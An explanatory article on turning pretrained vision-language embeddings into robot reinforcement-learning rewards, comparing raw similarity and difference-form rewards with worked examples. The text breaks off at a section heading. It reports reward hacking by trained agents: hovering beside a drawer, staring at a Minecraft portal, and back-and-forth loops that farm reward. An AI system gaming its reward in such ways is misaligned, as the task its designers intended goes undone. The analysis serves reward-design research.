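# Raw similarity rewards and difference-form rewards from pretrained vision-language embeddings

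## How a pretrained vision-language model is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After each action the machine receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that bring larger rewards. In robotics the reward has usually come from a formula written by a programmer, or from a person who watches the robot and marks each attempt. Since about 2022 researchers have also used neural networks already trained on large collections of images, captions or video. The network compares the robot's camera view with a picture or a sentence describing the finished task, and outputs a score for how near the robot is to its goal. The reward at each step can be either the score itself or the change in the score since the previous step, and these two rewards can train very different behaviour.

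### One drawer, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) task a robot arm with opening the middle drawer in a set, first in simulation and then on a real Franka arm. In simulation, the arm succeeds if it pulls the drawer out by at least 54 mm.

OpenAI's primer *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines a state s as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. In the drawer task, the state includes the exact position of every drawer and arm joint, but the observation may be only a camera image in which the gripper hides the handle. An action is a command to the motors that takes the world from state s to a next state s', and the reward is given for that step. The policy is the rule that picks an action from the current observation. Here it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters.

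An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to some end point. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes episodic tasks, which stop when the learner reaches a terminal state, from continuing tasks, which have no natural end. The designer of the drawer task can end the episode as soon as the drawer is open or let the arm continue until a fixed number of steps has passed. This choice determines how long the robot can keep collecting reward.

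The learner's aim is a high return, which is the total reward over the episode. Often the total gives less weight to later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.0001 if γ = 0.9. Discounting gives the robot a higher return for opening the drawer sooner, and it keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. As OpenAI points out, programmers often set out to maximise the undiscounted sum but still use γ inside the algorithm to estimate a state's value, which is the expected return from that state onward.

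### Why robots need a reward that works from pictures

In a simulator, the drawer's reward takes one line of code because the program already has the drawer's position in memory. On a real robot, the program doesn't have that information. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes workarounds from several projects. One team fitted an inertial sensor to measure the angles of a door and its handle for a door-opening task. Another used motion capture to measure a walking robot's speed. A third, working on grasping, compared images with and without the object and read the position of the gripper's fingers. Each method is specific to its task, so a new task needs a new method.

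Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that, to give a robot a reward, an engineer must either add sensors to the environment or build the vision system that learning from camera images was supposed to make unnecessary. According to Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) in *RoboReward*, real-robot learning still depended on hand-labelled episodes or on brittle reward formulas tuned by trial and error.

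A person can always press a button when the drawer is open, but a signal that comes only at the end gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from, because an arm moving more or less at random will rarely open a drawer. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a signal cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that does nothing or undoes earlier work. Roboticists would like a numerical reward at every step, computed from the camera alone, for any task that somebody can describe.

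### From two embeddings to a score

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The useful information is in which arrows point in similar directions, and that depends on the training. No single coordinate has an agreed meaning.

The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map to the same embedding space. Each training step embeds a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of all N × N possible pairings, of which N are true pairs. For each image, the similarities are converted into probabilities over the texts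 in the batch, and the loss is high when the true text has a low probability. The same is done for each text over the images. Training therefore raises the similarity of the true pairs relative to the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 others.

The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

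The numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The main alternative is the ordinary straight-line distance, or L2 distance, with a minus sign in front so that higher still means nearer:

−‖a − b‖

Its highest possible value is 0.

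A made-up example with two coordinates shows how this becomes a score. The goal has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), an image of the closed drawer has (1, 0), and an image of the half-open drawer has (0.8, 0.6). The images' cosine similarities to the goal are 0.60 and 0.96, where a perfect match scores 1. Their negative distances to the goal are −0.89 and −0.28, where a perfect match scores 0. When all embeddings have length one, as here, the two scores always rank images in the same order, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. But the gaps between images differ. The first half of the pull raises the cosine score by 0.36 and the second half by only 0.04, while the distance score rises by 0.61 and then 0.28. A reward built on changes in the score reflects these uneven gains.

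The goal can be described in words. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated robot with the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of a phrase, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and its embedding of the current camera image. CLIP embeds the phrase once, and each step then requires one pass through the image encoder.

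The goal can also be an image of the finished task, here a photograph of the open drawer. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) uses such images with an encoder called VIP and the negative L2 distance. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system from an overlapping team that accepts both kinds of goal in one shared space. Neither kind is clearly better. A sentence is quick to write but leaves out physical detail, such as how far the drawer should open. A goal image includes that detail, but someone has to produce it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the score can then react to a shifted camera or a rearranged table as well as to the task.

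Whatever the goal, Φ(s) stands for the score of state s. The encoder receives only a camera image of the state, so if the gripper blocks the view of the drawer, states with the drawer at quite different positions can get much the same score.

The score may also peak at the goal without rising steadily on the way there. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee a steady rise, because it matches still images to captions and involves no notion of time. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP score in MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a small car has to climb a hill. The score peaked near the summit, but the curve leading up to it was poorly shaped, and training with this reward failed. Training succeeded once they drew the hill and the car with realistic textures and added a second sentence describing the scene in its neutral state. The second sentence lets the program discount image features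 that are unrelated to the difference between the neutral state and the goal.

VIP trains an embedding to reflect the time remaining until a goal is reached. It uses videos of people doing everyday things and treats the last frame of each clip as the goal. Each step before the goal appears gets a reward of −1, so a frame's value reflects the discounted number of steps remaining. Training makes the negative distance between two embeddings behave like that value. Frames near the end of a clip should therefore lie closer to the final frame than frames from the beginning. LIV combines this objective with CLIP's, starting from CLIP's weights and training further on video of people working in kitchens.

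### Paying the level or paying the change

Once there is a score, somebody has to decide what to pay. There are two basic answers. The raw similarity reward is the score of the state just reached:

r = Φ(s')

The plain difference is the change in score over the step:

r = Φ(s') − Φ(s)

A related formula, the discounted difference γΦ(s') − Φ(s), comes from the theory of potential-based shaping, where it is added to a separate signal that the task is done. The choice between raw similarity and the undiscounted difference matters because an arm that stops in front of the half-open drawer in the example keeps earning 0.96 at every step under the first and zero under the second.

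Any score that exists at every step can be used as the reward directly, or the reward can be the change in that score from one step to the next. This choice is easy to confuse with the choice of model because published methods often differ in both. Rocamonde and colleagues used the cosine itself, computed with CLIP, while Ma and colleagues, in VIP, used the difference, computed with their own encoder. Comparing their results therefore compares evaluators and reward formulas at once. *MineDojo* (2022), a project on agents that play the video game Minecraft, tested both formulas with a single evaluator, MineCLIP, which estimates the probability that a short video matches a task description rather than one of several wrong descriptions. Its DIRECT reward is this probability minus the level expected from blind guessing, with negative values set to zero, and its DELTA reward is the change in the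 probability from one step to the next.

Some work avoids choosing between raw and difference-form rewards by scoring each attempt only once. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues used LIV's similarity between the instruction and the last frame as the reward for the whole episode. This is a legitimate design, but it loses the step-by-step guidance that made these scores attractive.

### From frozen embeddings to trained progress models

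The evaluators of 2022 and 2023 mostly used a frozen general-purpose encoder, with no further training on the robot's task, and computed a similarity between embeddings. Zhang and colleagues describe the output of such frozen models as a semantic prior more than a calibrated measure of progress, and note that it often needs normalising, thresholding or differencing before it can serve as a reward. By 2025 and 2026, many groups were instead training large vision-language models to predict task progress directly.

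Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built Robometer, for example, by training a vision-language model with four billion parameters on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For a successful recording of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so progress rises evenly from near 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no obvious progress curve, so the team used them for comparisons, in which the model picks the better of two recordings. They also trained it on stretches of successful video played backwards, with falling targets, and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, with a target of zero. The finished model takes the instruction and the video so far and gives a progress estimate for each frame, along with a probability that the task is complete. Lee and colleagues trained their RoboReward models to give a coarser score, a single mark from 1 to 5 for a whole episode.

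Assuming that progress rises steadily over a clip is crude, because real attempts stall and go wrong. For long tasks, *Grana* (2026) replaces this assumption with target curves that drop when a subtask fails and rise again during the retry, without losing the credit for completed subtasks.

Some recent methods still use a model with no reward training. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that a frozen video-language model assigns to the task being complete as the reward, and reports results competitive with a trained reward model. Liang and colleagues found a large gap, however, when they measured how closely each model's estimates follow the passage of time in successful videos from unfamiliar scenes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TOPReward scored 0.40 and Robometer scored 0.94. This test suits Robometer, which learned from t/T targets, but Robometer also scored much higher at ranking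 failed, partial and successful attempts (0.64 against 0.13).

Even with better evaluators, designers must still choose whether to reward the score itself or its change. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the training recipe published with Robometer rewards the predicted progress at each step minus a fixed penalty, and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. This is a raw reward with a step penalty and a stopping rule added. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, two trained models from 2025, instead predict the change between two observations directly. The same choice arises without a learned evaluator. For one of their comparison runs on the drawer task, Luo and colleagues rewarded the step-to-step increase in the simulator's own measure of task completion.

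## The two forms of reward and what each adds up to over an episode

The reward for a single step can be a poor guide to the return that a learner maximises. Under raw similarity, a hundred small rewards for hovering beside the drawer add up to a large return. With a difference-form reward, most of the terms cancel in the sum, and the remainder depends on one number in the reward formula and another in the learning algorithm.

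### Adding up the differences

Both difference-form rewards fit one formula:

r = cΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here c is 1 for the plain difference and γ for the discounted difference. The learner adds up these rewards with a return discount β. We use separate letters for c and β because a programmer can set them separately, on purpose or by accident.

In an episode of three steps, the robot starts in s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Its return is

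G = [cΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + β[cΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + β²[cΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The score of s₁ appears twice. Arriving there earns cΦ(s₁), and leaving one step later costs βΦ(s₁), so the net contribution is (c − β)Φ(s₁). The same happens with s₂, except that both terms carry an extra factor of β. The robot only leaves s₀ and only arrives at s₃, so each of their scores appears once. For an episode of T steps, the same bookkeeping gives

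G = −Φ(s₀) + (c − β) Σ β^(t−1) Φ(s_t) + c β^(T−1) Φ(s_T)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The return from the raw similarity reward is simpler:

G_raw = Σ β^(t−1) Φ(s_t), with t from 1 to T

The robot has not yet acted at s₀, so it can influence Φ only at the middle states and the last one. If c is larger than β, time spent in high-scoring states raises the return, much as it does under raw similarity. If c equals β, the middle states have no effect on the return.

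If c is smaller than β, spending time in high-scoring states lowers the return. This can happen by accident when a programmer writes γ = 0.99 into the reward but judges policies by their undiscounted total reward. Every state between the first and last then contributes −0.01 times its score.

| c (in the reward) | β (in the return) | Return over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ | γ | γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) |
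| 1 | 1 | Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) |
| 1 | γ, below 1 | (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t) + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) |

**Discounted difference, same discount in the return.** If the episode never ends and the scores stay within fixed limits, γ^T shrinks to zero and the return is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does. This reward alone therefore does not distinguish between policies, so designers add it to a task reward. *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, adds the discounted difference of a model's progress predictions to the environment's own reward for a robot. If the episode ends at step T, the return also includes γ^T Φ(s_T), which is 0.37 times the final score after 100 steps with γ = 0.99. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting the score of every terminal state to zero.

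When the reward is the plain difference between successive scores, with no discounting, the return is the final score minus the starting score, even if the robot wanders, stalls or undoes its own work on the way. The best policy therefore ends in the highest-scoring state the robot can reach, and the reward is right for the task if the task is done in that state.

*Tev* (2026), a project on training software agents, uses a score that equals 1 exactly when a separate checking program accepts the finished work, so any successful attempt outscores any failed one. Failed attempts score higher when more of their work is correct, and the designers accept that this changes the original pass-or-fail objective. A cosine between two embeddings has no fixed value that indicates success. An open drawer might score 0.30 in one kitchen and 0.26 in another, and an irrelevant view might score 0.33.

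When the plain difference reward is summed with discounting, the scores of the middle states no longer cancel, and their total weight grows with the length of the episode. The weights on all the states after the start add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of those states' scores, minus the starting score. With γ = 0.99, the last state has 61% of the weight in a 50-step episode and 37% in a 100-step episode. In a 500-step episode it has less than 1%, so the robot is in effect maximising the discounted sum of raw scores.

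### The identity behind VIP's reward

VIP's reward, the plain difference of a negative embedding distance, is of this last kind. Ma and colleagues split it into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = (1 − γ)Φ(s') + [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]

The two terms containing γ cancel, so the equation holds for any score. The bracket is the discounted difference, which contributes only the constant −Φ(s₀) to the return over an endless episode. The other part is the raw similarity reward multiplied by 1 − γ. Adding a constant to the return or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a learner with discount γ has the same best policy under the plain difference as under the raw score.

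Ma and colleagues conclude that their reward "preserves the optimal policy" while making learning more efficient and robust. That is correct, but "optimal" here means optimal for the raw embedding distance, and the equation does not involve the real task. Suppose the arm can block the camera in a way that brings the image closer to the goal photograph than any view of the open drawer. Blocking the camera is then the best policy under the raw distance, and it remains the best policy under the difference form.

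For episodes with a time limit, the match is only approximate. The exact relation between the two returns is

G_plain = (1 − γ) G_raw + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The extra term adds weight to the robot's final state. In VIP's simulated kitchen tasks, which lasted 50 or 100 steps, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would multiply that term by 0.61 or 0.37, respectively. In short episodes like these, the plain difference can favour a policy that finishes in a better state over one that spends longer in fairly good ones.

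### A worked example with the drawer

Some invented numbers show how far apart the totals can be. The arm has up to 100 steps, the return is undiscounted (β = 1), and the episode ends as soon as the drawer opens. The camera view scores 0.20 from the start through step 9. From step 10, the gripper is beside the handle and the view scores 0.28. If the arm pulls, the drawer is open at step 20 and the view scores 0.30. The evaluator works as intended here, since the finished task has the highest of the three scores.

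Under raw similarity, an arm that opens the drawer earns

9 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.28 + 0.30 = 4.90

and an arm that reaches the handle and then hovers until time runs out earns

9 × 0.20 + 91 × 0.28 = 27.28

Hovering yields more than five times as much total reward because opening the drawer stops any further reward. Hovering comes out ahead even when the time limit is short, since its total is already 5.16 at a limit of 21 steps. A designer could add a success bonus, but it would have to exceed 22.38 in this example, or 274 with a limit of 1,000 steps.

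The plain differences add up to 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for opening the drawer and 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08 for hovering. Opening the drawer earns more reward, and the time limit does not affect either total.

Suppose the arm can also twist into a useless pose by step 10, and this pose happens to score 0.33 because of the camera angle. Holding it earns 31.83 under raw similarity and 0.13 under the plain difference, the highest total in each case. Taking differences removes the advantage of staying in an episode longer, but the robot still does best by ending in this pose because the false positive still has the highest score.

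| Behaviour | Total, raw similarity | Total, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer at step 20, episode ends | 4.90 | 0.10 |
| Hovers beside the handle to step 100 | 27.28 | 0.08 |
| Opens the drawer at step 20, episode runs on to step 100 | 28.90 | 0.10 |
| Holds the useless pose from step 10 to step 100 | 31.83 | 0.13 |

The third row changes only the stopping rule. If the episode continues after success and the arm leaves the drawer open, it keeps collecting 0.30 per step, so finishing earns 28.90 and hovering earns 27.28. In this example, lingering beside the handle comes from combining positive scores with an episode that ends on success, not from raw similarity alone.

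With the plain difference, a robot that stands still in front of the open drawer earns zero, so ending the episode there gives the same total as holding that state forever. This gives another way to read VIP's identity when the return is discounted. The plain-difference return equals 1 − γ times the raw return of the same episode extended by holding its final state forever, minus the starting score.

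### Dips, offsets and loops

Discounting can make hovering the better policy again, even under the plain difference. Suppose the gripper must cover the drawer handle to grasp it, so the score drops from 0.28 to 0.10 for ten steps before rising to 0.30 when the drawer opens. An arm already hovering at 0.28 can stay there and receive no further reward. If it goes ahead, it loses 0.18 at once and gains 0.20 ten steps later. The total is 0.02 without discounting, about 0.001 with γ = 0.99, and −0.06 with γ = 0.95. In the last case hovering is better, even though the open drawer has the higher score, because the later gain is discounted to less than the initial loss.

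The zero point of the score also matters, but only for raw similarity. Subtracting 1 from every score in the example changes the start to −0.80 and the open drawer to −0.70, but keeps the order of the images and the gaps between their scores. Under raw similarity, opening the drawer at step 20 now totals −15.10 and hovering totals −72.72, so the robot does better to finish than to hover. But it also does better to end the episode in any other way. If a collision with the table stops the episode, an arm that crashes on its first step totals about −0.80, a much higher reward than for opening the drawer. The plain differences still total 0.10 and 0.08, since the offset cancels.

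Of the two common similarity measures, negative L2 distance is never above zero, while the cosine between an image and a matching caption is usually positive. Under raw similarity, switching from cosine to negative L2 distance may therefore lead a robot to end the episode early instead of prolonging it.

The cancellation also depends on giving negative reward when the score falls. Suppose a designer rewards increases in the score but sets all decreases to zero. The arm can then approach the handle, back away and approach again, receiving 0.08 for each approach. If each approach and each retreat takes ten steps, the arm can approach five times before step 100, for a total reward of 0.40, compared with 0.10 for opening the drawer.

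*Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop without penalizing descents. In this benchmark, a simulated humanoid robot must climb a ladder and change a light bulb. Distances come from the simulator, and no embeddings are used. The robot receives a climbing reward for height only when it exceeds its previous maximum in that episode. These rewards add up to the maximum height reached minus the starting height, however often the robot climbs up and down.

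The same climbing reward includes a small raw term, which shows how misleading per-step weights can be. Height gain and the success bonus each have a weight of 500, while contact with the ladder has a weight of 0.25 and is rewarded at every step. An episode lasts 120 seconds at 50 steps per second, or 6,000 steps. By the printed formula, a robot that keeps both hands and both feet on the ladder throughout would collect 1,500 from contact alone, three times a single success bonus. Discounting keeps such a term small in practice, since with γ = 0.99 an endless stream of 0.25 per step is worth only 25.

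### Keeping some of the middle on purpose

In all of these cases, the middle states either cancel or re-enter the total as a side effect of the learner's discount. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the weight of the middle states an explicit setting. Its learners are language agents that write text commands to do household chores in ALFWorld and school-science tasks in ScienceWorld, both simulated environments. A frozen vision-language model scores the agent's situation on a scale of milestones for the task. In one task involving a cup, seeing the cup scores 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40.

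The reward is the task reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and the learner adds it up with a return discount of γρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. In the general formula this means c = γ and β = γρ, so each middle state has the weight

γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(t−1)

When ρ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel, as in ordinary potential-based shaping. When ρ = 0, the learner considers only the next step. Zhao and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, which gives β = 0.9405 and a weight of 0.0495 on the first state after the current one, with the weights on later states fading over roughly 17 steps. They point out that this is no longer the policy-invariant construction when ρ is strictly between 0 and 1.

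They give up invariance because they want the return to reflect how an attempt unfolds. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, they compare two agents over three steps. One reaches a score of 1 on the first step and stays there, while the other stays at 0 until the last step. Both end at 1, but the early agent's return is higher by 1 − ρ², or about 0.10 when ρ = 0.95. An agent that reaches 1, drops to 0 and then returns to 1 loses ρ(1 − ρ), or about 0.05, compared with one that stays at 1.

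Setting γ to 1 in this formula turns the reward into the plain difference, with ρ as the return discount. The World Potential Model's formula therefore includes VIP's as a special case. Zhao and colleagues interpret the weighted return as the expected score at a random future moment minus the current score, where the chance of stopping at each step is 1 − ρ. That moment is 20 steps ahead on average for ρ = 0.95, and 100 steps ahead for a robot that learns from plain differences with a discount of 0.99.

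A smaller ρ also discounts the task reward more heavily. Success 40 steps ahead keeps 67% of its value with a discount of 0.99 but 9% with 0.9405. In all six combinations of agent and environment, training with the method still beat a baseline that used only the final outcome, by 5.1 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on ScienceWorld, where success rose from 66.4% to 74.7%. These results are good evidence that the milestone scores help, but weaker evidence about ρ, because the baseline had no milestone scores and Zhao and colleagues did not systematically vary ρ.

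### Rewards with "delta" in their description

The formula also helps to sort published rewards, whose names can be misleading. A reward is a raw similarity reward if a robot keeps receiving it while standing still in a high-scoring state, even if the reward's formula contains a subtraction.

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, introduced a framework called ZeST with two kinds of score. Write ψ for the encoder. The "raw" version compares ψ of the current image with ψ of the goal image. The "delta" version compares two displacements:

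ψ(current image) − ψ(first image of the episode)

ψ(goal image) − ψ(image of the situation before the task)

The user supplies a pair of pictures, such as a closed microwave and an open one, and the score measures whether the robot's scene has changed in the same direction. Within an episode the first image is fixed, so the score depends only on the current state and is another way of computing Φ(s).

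In the earlier two-coordinate example, the embedding of the closed drawer was (1, 0), that of the half-open drawer was (0.8, 0.6) and that of the goal was (0.6, 0.8). Measured from the closed drawer, the displacement so far is (−0.2, 0.6) and the desired displacement is (−0.4, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.99, so an arm that stops with the drawer half open collects a reward of 0.99 at every step.

Delta features can still produce a better score. Cui and colleagues found that delta features separated goal images from other images more cleanly than raw features did, for both image and text goals. They then used the similarity itself as the reward for a simulated kitchen robot that learned from a fixed set of recordings. It reached 90.8% of expert performance, compared with 80.7% for a robot that imitated the recordings. The robot learned without new trial and error, so it had little opportunity to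 discover that hovering could increase its total reward.

In 2023 Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used a ZeST reward in one version of their method, LAMP. They took the dot product of the image displacement with the difference between two sentences, such as "open microwave" and "close microwave". If d stands for that difference between the sentence embeddings, the reward expands to

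ψ(current image) · d − ψ(first image) · d

The displacement from the first frame is Φ(s_t) − Φ(s₀), the score minus a constant. In the 100-step drawer example, subtracting the starting score of 0.20 at every step leaves totals of 0.90 for opening the drawer and 7.28 for hovering, so hovering still earns far more. Unlike the plain difference, which counts each gain once, when it happens, the displacement counts the whole gain again at every later step.

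LAMP's main reward comes from R3M, a model trained on video of people with written descriptions. The reward is computed from the first frame, the current frame and the instruction, so it belongs in the same class. Lingering is less of a danger in LAMP than the formula alone suggests, because the robot received this reward only in a preliminary phase, where a separate reward for novelty had 90% of the weight. Adeniji and colleagues judged such scores too noisy to define a task, so the robot then learned each real task from a reward computed from the simulator's state.

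The word "shaping" causes similar confusion. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, trained embeddings that place states close together if the agent can easily move between them. What they called reward shaping was an equal mix of the negative distance to the goal, given at every step, and a reward for reaching the goal. The distance part is a raw similarity reward with scores below zero, so longer episodes tend to add up to a lower total. It is not potential-based shaping, because it does not subtract the previous state's score.

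Recent work with trained progress models uses both forms, sometimes in the same paper. *Large Reward Models* (2026) defines an "absolute progress" reward, which may use the first image as an anchor, and a "temporal contrastive" reward, which compares the current image with an earlier one. Absolute progress is a raw reward when given at each step, even with the anchor. The contrastive reward is closer to a plain difference, but the return formula applies to it only if its outputs equal the differences of some single score Φ.

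A model that judges pairs of images directly does not guarantee that. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when a system infers progress from a chain of pairwise judgments. The errors can also let a robot arm earn reward repeatedly by moving back and forth. Suppose the model outputs +1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 for little change. An arm that moves quickly towards the handle earns +1. If it then moves back slowly enough, each small retreat earns 0, and it can earn the +1 again on its next approach.

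## Exploits seen when raw similarity is the reward

In the drawer example, which used invented numbers, hovering earned more than five times as much raw similarity reward as opening the drawer. A real learner may never find such a policy, or may fail for another reason first. In published training runs, some agents stopped and watched an object that the task required them to use, while others learned the task. In several of the failures, the evaluator's poor ranking of states probably did more damage than the repeated reward.

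### Staring in Minecraft

The best-known case comes from *MineDojo*, whose learner is a game character and not a robot, although it too works from a camera view and a sentence. Its rewards all start from MineCLIP's output, the probability P that the last 16 frames match the task's sentence and not one of the wrong ones. With N sentences in total, the project tried three versions:

- DIRECT: r = max(P − 1/N, 0)
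- DIRECT-Naive: r = P
- DELTA: r = P now − P one step earlier

*RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft agent with the DIRECT reward, used 32 sentences, so the guessing level, 1/N, was about 0.03. DIRECT and DIRECT-Naive are both raw similarity rewards, and DELTA is the plain difference reward.

When the target was a stationary object, such as a nether portal (a doorway to another region of the game), agents that received the raw probability as reward learned to stare at it instead of moving closer or interacting with it. A portal seen from a distance may already match the words "find a nether portal" quite well, and a character that stands still keeps the match and the reward until the episode ends. DELTA gives no reward for standing still, so the project used it for four tasks: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet.

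*MineDojo* reports observing the staring but doesn't give the number of runs that showed it or DIRECT's success rate on those tasks. Its published comparison covers four animal tasks, and DELTA did badly on them.

| Task | DIRECT | DIRECT-Naive | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

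These are average success rates over three training runs, and the runs varied widely (milking a cow scored 64.5 ± 37.1). On the animal tasks, the agents also received a reward from the game when they succeeded. Agents trained with that success reward alone scored 0.3% at best, so DIRECT made a large difference. It did as well as or better than a hand-written reward on the two cow tasks, but much worse on the two sheep tasks, where the hand-written reward reached 52.3% and 41.9%.

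DIRECT also helped in a third group of tasks, fighting monsters. The success rate against spiders rose from 47.8% with the success reward alone to 80.5%, and against zombies from 8.8% to 47.3%. Success rates against two harder monsters stayed at or near zero.

DIRECT and DIRECT-Naive are both raw rewards, but DIRECT-Naive failed about as badly as DELTA, the difference-form reward. The gap between DIRECT and DIRECT-Naive comes entirely from subtracting the guessing level and cutting off negative values, which discards the evaluator's least certain outputs. DELTA used the probability without this cleaning, so the table is not a fair comparison of raw and difference-form rewards. A fairer test would clean the score before taking differences, which the published comparison does not do.

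With DELTA, agents found the portal in 37.4% of test episodes and the ocean in 33.4%, dug a hole in 91.6% and laid carpet in 97.6%. With a simpler version of MineCLIP, which averages the frames and ignores their order, they found the portal in 89.8% and the ocean in 54.3%. But MineCLIP was also used to classify episodes as successes or failures in this group of tasks. Its classifications agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 recordings per task, half of them successes, but this does not guarantee the same agreement for an agent trained to raise its score.

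### Why animals and portals might differ

*MineDojo* reports that DIRECT works well for creatures that run around and poorly for static objects, but offers little explanation. A likely reason is that the character can't keep earning reward by standing still when the target is an animal. If the cow walks out of view, P falls and the DIRECT reward stops, so the character has to follow. Following brings it close enough to milk or hit the cow, and the success reward then takes over.

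Under DELTA, by contrast, the character loses reward when a cow wanders out of view and gains reward when another wanders in, even though it caused neither change. These gains and losses cancel over a long episode, but from step to step they hide the effect of the character's own actions.

The two groups also differ in that the animal tasks had a success reward and the portal task had none. A character that had found a good view of the portal therefore had little incentive to go further. The hand-written rewards in the same project gave 200 for success. A bonus that large, if it is within easy reach, outweighs any amount of staring, because even the highest possible DIRECT reward, collected forever, adds up to less than 100 at the project's discount factor of 0.99.

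Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on the MineCLIP score tend to stare at their target from a distance, which hinders hunting because hunting takes repeated contact with an animal. They also plotted the score while a character walked up to a cow, and found that the score rose and fell with no relation to the character's distance from the cow.

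This points to a different cause. Lingering means the agent stays in a good state because it keeps receiving reward there. Misalignment, as robotics papers often call it, means the score does not accurately reflect which states are good. If the score is no higher at one block from the cow than at ten, neither reward gives the agent a reason to approach, though DELTA would stop rewarding it for staring.

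Jiang and Lu changed the score but still rewarded the agent at every step. They modified MineCLIP to mark which patches of the image show the cow, then rewarded the agent for having many of these patches near the centre of its view. The agent can still get reward by looking at the cow, but it gets more when it is close and has the cow in the crosshair, which is where an attack works. With this reward, agents learned skills that they had failed to learn with the original MineCLIP score.

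Comparing the score of the state where the agent stopped with the score of the finished task distinguishes the two problems. If the finished task scores higher, the evaluator ranks the two states correctly, and the agent stopped because it kept collecting reward for staying there, because the score drops before the task is finished, or because it never discovered the last step. If the stopping state scores as high or higher, the evaluator is wrong, and taking differences will not correct it.

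### Tasks that consist of staying put

Staying in a high-scoring state is a fault only if the robot is supposed to do something else. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP's raw cosine similarity to reward a simulated humanoid for taking up a pose and holding it, so a robot that reached the highest-scoring state and stayed there had done the task. They did not tune the text descriptions.

| Pose | Success rate |
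|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Success meant holding the pose for at least half of a 100-step episode. One of the researchers judged 100 recordings per pose, which could have introduced some bias. The researchers think this robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its simulated feet are round. They attribute the failures with hands on hips and crossed arms to CLIP, since both poses look much like ordinary standing. If that is right, the robot found a state that scored nearly as well as the intended pose, so it had little incentive to change.

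The result depended heavily on which CLIP model supplied the reward. On kneeling, three smaller models gave 0% success and the largest public one gave 100%. The scores' ability to separate images of kneeling from other images improved only gradually with model size, so a modest improvement in the score was enough to raise success from 0% to 100%. The simulator's appearance also affected the result. With the original colours and camera, the largest model reached 36%. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

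These successes are not evidence against difference-form rewards. Rocamonde and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.95, so the plain difference gives the final state after 100 steps a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. By VIP's identity, the plain difference would have had almost the same best policy as raw similarity.

### High scores in the wrong place

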